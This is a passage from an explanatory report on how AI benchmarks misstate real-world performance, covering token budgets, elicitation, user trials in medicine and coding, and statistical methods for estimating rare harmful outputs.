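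| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
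| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

Typical budgets substantially understated performance on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the coding benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from a high budget. Published budgets for TerminalBench range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% across the two coding benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so an evaluation at the low end would understate performance far more.

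On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. A plausible reason is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, for example by running code, and it has no such check on medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat curve could also come from their harness or the grading.

The steadiest growth came from cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget B:

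success(B) ≈ α + β · log₂ B

Each doubling of the budget adds about β points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. The gains must eventually stop because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but they had not stopped at AISI's usual limits. For about 8% of its tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

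Scores also depend on how a model divides its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together had the same budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The mathematics problems seem to need more uninterrupted work than a short attempt allows.

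### Why a fixed budget can hide progress

A token cap affects long tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, using 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^p, with p between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. There was a lot of variation around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. One of AISI's longest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

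If newer models are better at long tasks, a low token cap hides much of their improvement. Suppose an older model succeeds on 20% of tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens and gains 2 points each time the budget doubles, while its successor starts at 24% and gains 5. At 64 million tokens, after five doublings, they reach 30% and 49%. The successor then leads by 19 points, but a developer who tests only at 2 million tokens will report a lead of 4.

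AISI found this effect in its cyber tests, where a smaller token budget understated both how capable the best models were and how quickly they were improving. It estimated the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. Among models released over the past year, the trend in this horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, if the horizon appeared to double every eight months at 2.5 million tokens, it would double every five months at 50 million.

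McFadyen and colleagues examined where the improvement came from on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six. On five, they were also more reliable at the tasks they could solve, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four.

A test that allows only one attempt may instead overstate the newest models' lead for users who can try ten times and recognise the right answer. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones when the researchers split the budget into ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only six models.

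### The elicitation gap

*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to get the best performance from a model. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance they measure and the best the model could achieve with better prompts, tools, scaffolding or a larger budget. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for reducing this gap, such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, choosing the best of several answers and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing would.

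Nobody knows a model's best possible performance, so evaluators can only estimate the gap between it and the measured score. One way is to measure a baseline, improve the setup and measure again. Evaluators should develop their improvements on separate practice tasks. If they tune the prompts on the test questions, some of the apparent gain will disappear on new questions, and they will overestimate the gap.

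METR (2024) proposed a method that takes less work. Evaluators do some basic elicitation, then read the remaining failures and judge which ones moderate extra effort would easily fix. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 15 of its 60 failures came from wrongly formatted commands. If a better prompt turned all 15 into successes, the success rate would be 55%. If those 15 attempts succeeded only as often as the other 85, it would be about 47%. The estimated gap is therefore between 7 and 15 points.

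The result depends on how evaluators classify failures. A malformed command might be something a developer could fix in an afternoon, or it might show that the model loses track of its instructions. METR warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that evaluators can overestimate capability if they treat genuine failures as spurious. The method also aims to measure only the capability that moderate effort could reach, so a determined attacker might achieve more.

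### When the score is too high

More elicitation doesn't always bring a score closer to deployed performance. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses for its games, showed them only three of the games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness helped only where its strategies fitted the game, so a score from games that suit it would greatly overstate how well the system handles new ones.

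ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show how much a benchmark-specific harness can raise scores. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that scores from a harness with strategies specific to the benchmark measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. ARC Prize therefore refused to use such harnesses for its official leaderboard when the benchmark launched.

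This objection is weaker against Astra's adapter score because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any developer can turn on, and they contain no advice about the games. It may be stronger against a harness from Nvidia that, according to TNW, took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level, depending on how much Nvidia tailored that harness to the games.

Scores can also include successes that users can't identify. The main analysis by McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer, as might happen in real use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether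 the model was right, but 9.3 points when it did not. A programmer with a good set of tests can provide such feedback, but a patient asking about symptoms usually can't.

A simple setup mistake can also inflate a score. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that the correct answer came first in all 500 questions of their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the answers, that strategy scored 23.8%.

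Cost is another reason to doubt a high score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the private set still contains its original 55 games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Few customers would pay that much more to have a puzzle solved. But a large token budget is not always expensive. AISI's cyber runs, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Many companies and criminals could easily afford that.

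### The upper limit and the typical value

A risk assessment estimates what someone could make a model do. An attacker may need only one success, and can build a harness for a single target even if it works on nothing else. Such tuning would make a benchmark score misleading for a general customer, but it is part of the threat being assessed. AISI therefore matches its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different attackers. Results at the low end of the budget range also matter, because they show what people with little money could do. As token prices fall, those people will be able to afford some capabilities that are expensive today.

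Irregular's measure of *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, links the budget to what an attacker would have to pay. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce four and ten at $20 produce five. The cost per success is $20, $12.50 and $40 respectively. AISI and Irregular found in their own data that cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. A small budget cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, while a very large one mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can afford repeated failures may still choose the large budget if the success is valuable enough.

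Buyers usually want to know how a model will typically perform with the tools and budget they will use. Manik and Wang tested seven open models on four benchmarks with three styles of prompt, and recorded speed and memory use as well as accuracy. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the best overall score, at 0.776. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B reached 0.758 when its prompt included worked examples, so a buyer with limited memory would lose less than 0.02 by choosing it. Changing the prompt style also changed the order of the models, so a comparison is more useful to buyers if it uses the prompts they plan to use, even if another style produces higher scores.

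### Reporting a curve instead of a point

With a plot of score against computing budget, a buyer can find the score at a budget they can afford, and a risk assessor can check whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. If it is, that last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with that harness.

McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the final doubling of the budget:

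slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope of the score curve is the gain in points per tenfold increase in budget, and a slope below 1 is treated as nearly flat. For example, a gain of 0.6 points over the last doubling is a slope of about 2, so the curve is still rising. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve new tasks.

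To compare models, McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same protocol over the same wide range of budgets. Each curve of score against budget applies to only one harness, so a model needs a separate curve for each harness that matters. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* partly does this by connecting a model's results at different reasoning levels and separating its two harnesses. But reasoning level is not the same as budget. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort scored highest and cost the least, probably because better play finished the games sooner.

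Curves are expensive to produce, since reliable results require many tasks and several long attempts at each. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget performance from lower-budget runs but treats this as an open question. A curve also can't show what a missing tool would add or how much computing people use in practice. A company can find its place on the curve from its token bills, while a regulator would need usage data from the developer.

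## The people who use the system and judge its work

In most deployed use, a person decides what to tell the model, interprets the reply and chooses whether to act on it. A benchmark that skips those steps scores the model's answer, while the target quantity is often the person's decision or finished work. The two are related as follows:

person's success = s × u + (1 − s) × v

Here, s is the share of conversations in which the model gives the right answer, u is the share of those in which the person adopts it, and v is the share of the other conversations in which the person gets the right answer anyway. A benchmark estimates s, usually with questions that contain everything the model needs, and s falls if people leave out something important. The benchmark doesn't measure u or v.

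### A trial of medical advice

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that measured this difference. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The 1,298 participants matched the demographics of the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

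The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

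| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People in the control group | 47.0% | about 43% |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points more often than their users did. They chose the right action only about 12 points more often than their users, mainly because the models were much worse at that task. The second gap probably matters more to a patient, who can go to hospital without knowing the diagnosis. People with a model chose the right action about as often as people without one.

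The models' ranking also depended on which task was measured. According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions, at 99.2%, and the worst at choosing an action, at 48.8%. GPT-4o was the best at choosing an action, at 64.7%.

Scores on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical exams, did not predict users' results in the trial any better. In 26 of the researchers' 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA than people using them scored in the trial, and some MedQA scores above 80% corresponded to user results below 20%.

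### Where the information was lost

Participants did not always tell the model the relevant details of their scenario. One participant whose scenario described gallstones mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that this kind of user error seemed to explain about half of the mistakes. That share is a rough estimate if it comes from the 30 conversations the researchers inspected by hand.

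The details participants gave also mattered. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o advised rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised emergency care. Sudden onset is a major warning sign for this kind of bleed, so the messages differed in a clinical fact and not only in phrasing, as news reports suggest. The first participant left that fact out, and GPT-4o did not prompt for it.

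More information was lost between the model's reply and the person's answer. VentureBeat reports that 65.7% of GPT-4o conversations contained at least one relevant condition, yet at most 34.5% of participants named one. In the formula above, s is 0.657, so u is at most 0.345 / 0.657, or about 0.53. If GPT-4o had named a relevant condition in every conversation and the rate of adoption had stayed the same, at most 53% of its users would have named one, not far above the control group's 47%.

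The rate was low partly because the right condition usually came with wrong ones. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and participants kept 1.33, of which about a third were correct. A benchmark that gives credit if any suggestion is right does not measure how well people choose among them.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* used the trial's data to divide the gap into steps:

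| Condition | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full scenario in a single message | 95% | |
| Patients' own words in a single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own words in a back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

A different order could change the split between the first two losses, but not their total of 31 points. Benchmark makers could remove those 31 points by collecting real patients' messages and testing whole conversations. In a shorter account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that no benchmark can measure the last step, because someone has to observe what patients do with the advice. They propose a form, BenchmarkCards, for benchmark makers to record such assumptions. Their figure of 30 points for the last step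 is what remained after the other two, so it would also include the effect of any other difference between the analysis and the trial.

People's opinions of the advice can't replace that observation. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* describes Abaluck and colleagues' study of health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. With a language model's help, the workers reconsidered their decisions and preferred the notes it had helped to write, but they did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

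### Simulated users

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. The Oxford researchers also tried this, telling a model to act as a patient, use everyday language, keep its messages short, and neither use medical knowledge nor invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. That was lower than the 94.9% estimated without a simulated user, but still at least 26 points too high.

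*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) helps explain the error. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a customer. The simulated users behaved more alike than people did. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and both habits can change how often the agent succeeds. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did, so using them as judges may inflate a score a second time.

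Real conversations can improve a user simulator. *ChatBench* (2025) recorded people answering benchmark questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, then had GPT-4o play the person. The simulator failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Fine-tuning it on the conversations about 237 of the questions raised the correlation between its predictions and the real results on the other questions by 22 to 26 points. Those other questions were of the same kind, though, so a developer with a different product would probably have to collect its own conversations.

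### Doubts about the size of the medical gap

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the result for models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the prompts. She sees the trial as a comparison between expert and lay users, with 94.9% as the score an expert could get from these models. Even under that interpretation, the figure is no better at predicting how well the public would do.

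The participants were also acting, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own. It is unclear which way this skews the results. Participants could copy details from the script that a frightened patient would forget, but they lacked a real patient's ability to answer follow-up questions that the script didn't cover. The Decoder adds that the researchers reached the models through a programming interface, without the system instructions that shape a product like ChatGPT, so the models may have been less helpful than the products people use.

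Test conditions can also make a medical model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a report that AI systems often fail to recognise emergencies. It tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on medical cases in two formats. One was an exam that forced a choice among four lettered levels of urgency, and the other used patient-style messages that the models could answer freely. Two of the five models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free answers to letters, and they agreed 94.7% of the time. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with natural messages, so the exam understated the models' accuracy by 6.5 points. However, researchers wrote the messages, so the experiment removed the forced choice but did not test how the models perform when real patients leave out details.

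### What people ask coding agents to do

Programmers also leave out information. Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family take their tasks from GitHub, a site where developers report bugs and request features in long, careful posts. *RealSWE* compared 1,229 problem statements from these benchmarks with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem or feature, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark statements contained so little. The real requests were also mostly casual, while 94% of the benchmark statements were formal.

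The researchers turned benchmark tasks into realistic requests in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each statement by the kind of information they carried. For a bug, the kinds were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and anything else. For a feature, they were the request, the motivation and anything else.
2. GPT-5.4 rewrote the sentences in the style of the real requests but kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged.
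3. The researchers kept only the kinds of information that real users include, in matching proportions. About three quarters of the new requests contained the problem or feature alone.

This required statements that originally contained every kind of information, and 403 did. Quality checks reduced these to 381 tasks, of which 192 were bug fixes and 189 were features. Each model attempted every task three times in each form, with the same code and tests.

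| Model | Original statements | Realistic requests | Change (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | 2nd to 3rd |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | 3rd to 4th |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | 4th to 2nd |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | 5th, unchanged |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | 6th, unchanged |
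| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | 7th, unchanged |

The average loss was 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro's new lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is half a point, less than the usual variation between runs, so a buyer should treat the two as equal on quality. MiMo costs about 6.5 cents per task and Qwen about 16, so a buyer who followed the original ranking would have chosen Qwen and paid more for no measurable benefit.

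To find out which missing information mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time for the four DeepSeek and MiMo models. Casual style alone made no significant difference. Removing the environment details, the steps to reproduce the bug and the miscellaneous information lowered success on bug fixes by 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, a significant drop for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model. Simply shortening the statements could therefore give a benchmark maker the wrong answer, because the effect depends on which information is removed.

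*RealSWE* may overstate the loss in actual use. It kept only the first request from each session, so the agent could not ask a question and the user could not correct it. The tests also stayed the same, so when a request doesn't say how the software should behave, an agent may choose a sensible behaviour that the tests reject but some users would accept. The seven models did not include the strongest available, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

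### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In a real project, the maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the official code. They may reject a change that passes the tests if it doesn't follow the project's conventions or if it breaks other parts of the software.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Because reviewers are not perfectly consistent, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and used the rejection rate for those to adjust the result. Overall, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

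An earlier, smaller METR study from 2025 found a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to merge. In both studies the agent had a single attempt and no feedback, so the test score overstates how much finished code an agent delivers unaided. A human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, and an agent might fix many of its faults in the same way. A developer willing to review and return the work would see a smaller gap, but would have to spend time reviewing.

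Pass rates also don't show how bad the failures are, which determines how much checking a person has to do. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for a 2016 data-analysis competition, all from the same instructions. Three did not run, and eight of the others were about as accurate as the middle-ranked human teams. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Any statistician would notice and discard such a result. A script with a typical error of 3 standard deviations would be harder to notice and perhaps more dangerous to someone without the training to question it.

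### Whether AI saves experienced developers time

A model that solves many tasks might still save people little time if they have to write requests, check results and fix mistakes. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

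The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Benchmark scores and the developers' own reports both suggested a benefit for this kind of work, but the measured effect was a slowdown. The sample was small, and it was unusual because these developers already knew their code extremely well. AI can help more when someone is new to a project.

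METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026 it published early estimates and explained why it did not trust them. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on completion time.

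The larger problem was selection, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that might make them do so on half of their tasks, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

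Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three quarters of the tasks on which AI helps, the remaining quarter make up only a fifth of the trial, and the measured saving is 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. The second trial therefore probably understated the benefit of AI, and METR thinks the tools had probably become more helpful since early 2025. It decided to change the experiment's design.

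### Novices in a biology laboratory

Knowledge tests suggest that language models could help untrained people with dangerous biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The test does not measure whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

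In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted five tasks that together stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without.

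With so few successes, the main outcome could hardly have shown a difference. The individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without models (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with a modest reduction in success, no effect or more than a doubling.

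The trial is decent evidence that a model with expert scores does not turn a novice into an expert. A risk assessor who inferred otherwise from the knowledge test would have overstated the danger from the average novice in mid-2025. The trial provides much less evidence about trained biologists, who have the manual skill that the novices lacked and would know which of a model's suggestions to trust.

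### The reply that the models were old

These trials all tested models that developers have since replaced. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, an OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the Oxford trial. The company cited internal data showing fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. It also said current models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

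Better medical knowledge alone would not have changed the Oxford result much, because the models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that "the problem was interaction with people" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). The change in follow-up questions is a stronger reply because it directly addresses the missing information.

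A larger trial supports that part of the reply. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a Google chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the model had to collect more information before its final answer, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions it chose itself. On average, these four were about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

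A benchmark that supplies the whole case in one message leaves the model nothing to ask, so it could give two chatbots the same score even if one interviews patients far better.

*SymptomAI* answers only part of the Oxford challenge. It counted a case as correct if the diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list of five, and it did not test whether users picked the right one or sought the right care. In the Oxford trial, about half of the gap arose at that stage. *SymptomAI* checked the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants reported receiving from a clinician. Its user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by 2026, so the results show the value of a better interview more than the value of a newer model.

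Records of ordinary use, which include newer models, are less reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT by people in four countries of the Global South. Its raters judged 33% to 48% of the answers about symptoms and conditions high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2.

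That trend is not proof that the models got worse, because nobody assigned people to models at random. Users may have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it, just as trust in model 3 changed its mix of sessions in the earlier example. Giving every model the same recorded questions would show whether the answers themselves had become riskier, but not what people did after reading them.

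## Rare failures, repeated use and long conversations

A benchmark usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send the most popular models billions of messages a day. Suppose a model fails once in every 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 prompts will show no failures about 90% of the time, but a million uses will produce about 100 failures.

If p is the chance of failure in one use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

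P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every use goes well. With p = 1/10,000, this comes to 9.5% for 1,000 uses, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. The expected number of failures is n × p, which is easy to mistake for a probability. At 10,000 uses it equals 1, yet there is still a 37% chance of no failure at all.

Even a small sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If a system fails on one in 10,000 prompts, most tests of 1,000 prompts would show a rate of zero, and the few that included a failure would show at least 0.1%, ten times the true rate, so the errors balance on average. But a developer who treats "no failures seen" as a finding about the whole deployment ignores the number of uses, which makes the system look safer than it is.

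The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 prompts without a failure. The limit holds only if the test prompts match the mix of prompts in real use.

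### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most products pick each word of a model's answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse. They gave each request to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the models' training. The single answer produced by choosing the most likely word at each step was rarely harmful. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

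| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A benchmark that samples one answer per request understates what a persistent user could obtain from any of these models, and it can also rank the models incorrectly. With few samples, the larger Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 samples it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen.

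Another language model judged the answers. Over so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through its errors alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests this judge errs less often than that, at least on refusals like Olmo's.

Few evaluators can afford 10,000 answers per request. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful answer a weight:

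weight = P(answer from original model) / P(answer from altered model)

If the alteration made a harmful answer 100 times as likely, that answer gets a weight of one hundredth. Averaging the weights over all samples, with zero for harmless ones, gives the original model's rate of harmful answers. This method matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

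Other methods don't alter the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift their sampling toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work through the model's ordinary interface and break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of long answers are very long and 10% of very long answers are runaway, the chance that a prompt produces a runaway answer is 1 in 1,000.

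They construct their prompts mathematically instead of taking them from users, so they present their results as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in real use. Sampling real conversations, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation, solves that problem but becomes less precise when failures are rare enough.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate risks at a volume that nobody has tested. Instead of recording whether each prompt produced a failure, they measure how close it came. The method has five steps:

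1. For each of m test prompts, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that an answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. Evaluators can sample many answers, or read the probability of one specific answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share S of prompts score at least that high. For the third-highest of 1,000, S is about 0.003.
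4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the deployment volume. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and in the pattern called Gumbel, log S falls in a straight line at the top end. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer:

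| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

An evaluator with 1,000 prompts can measure risks down to 1 in 1,000, and at that level even the worst prompt nearly always gets a safe answer. Extrapolating from these results, the evaluator would predict that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably include one that gets an unsafe answer about a fifth of the time.

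The forecast scores also give the chance of at least one bad answer overall. Since prompts differ, the formula at the start of this section becomes

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

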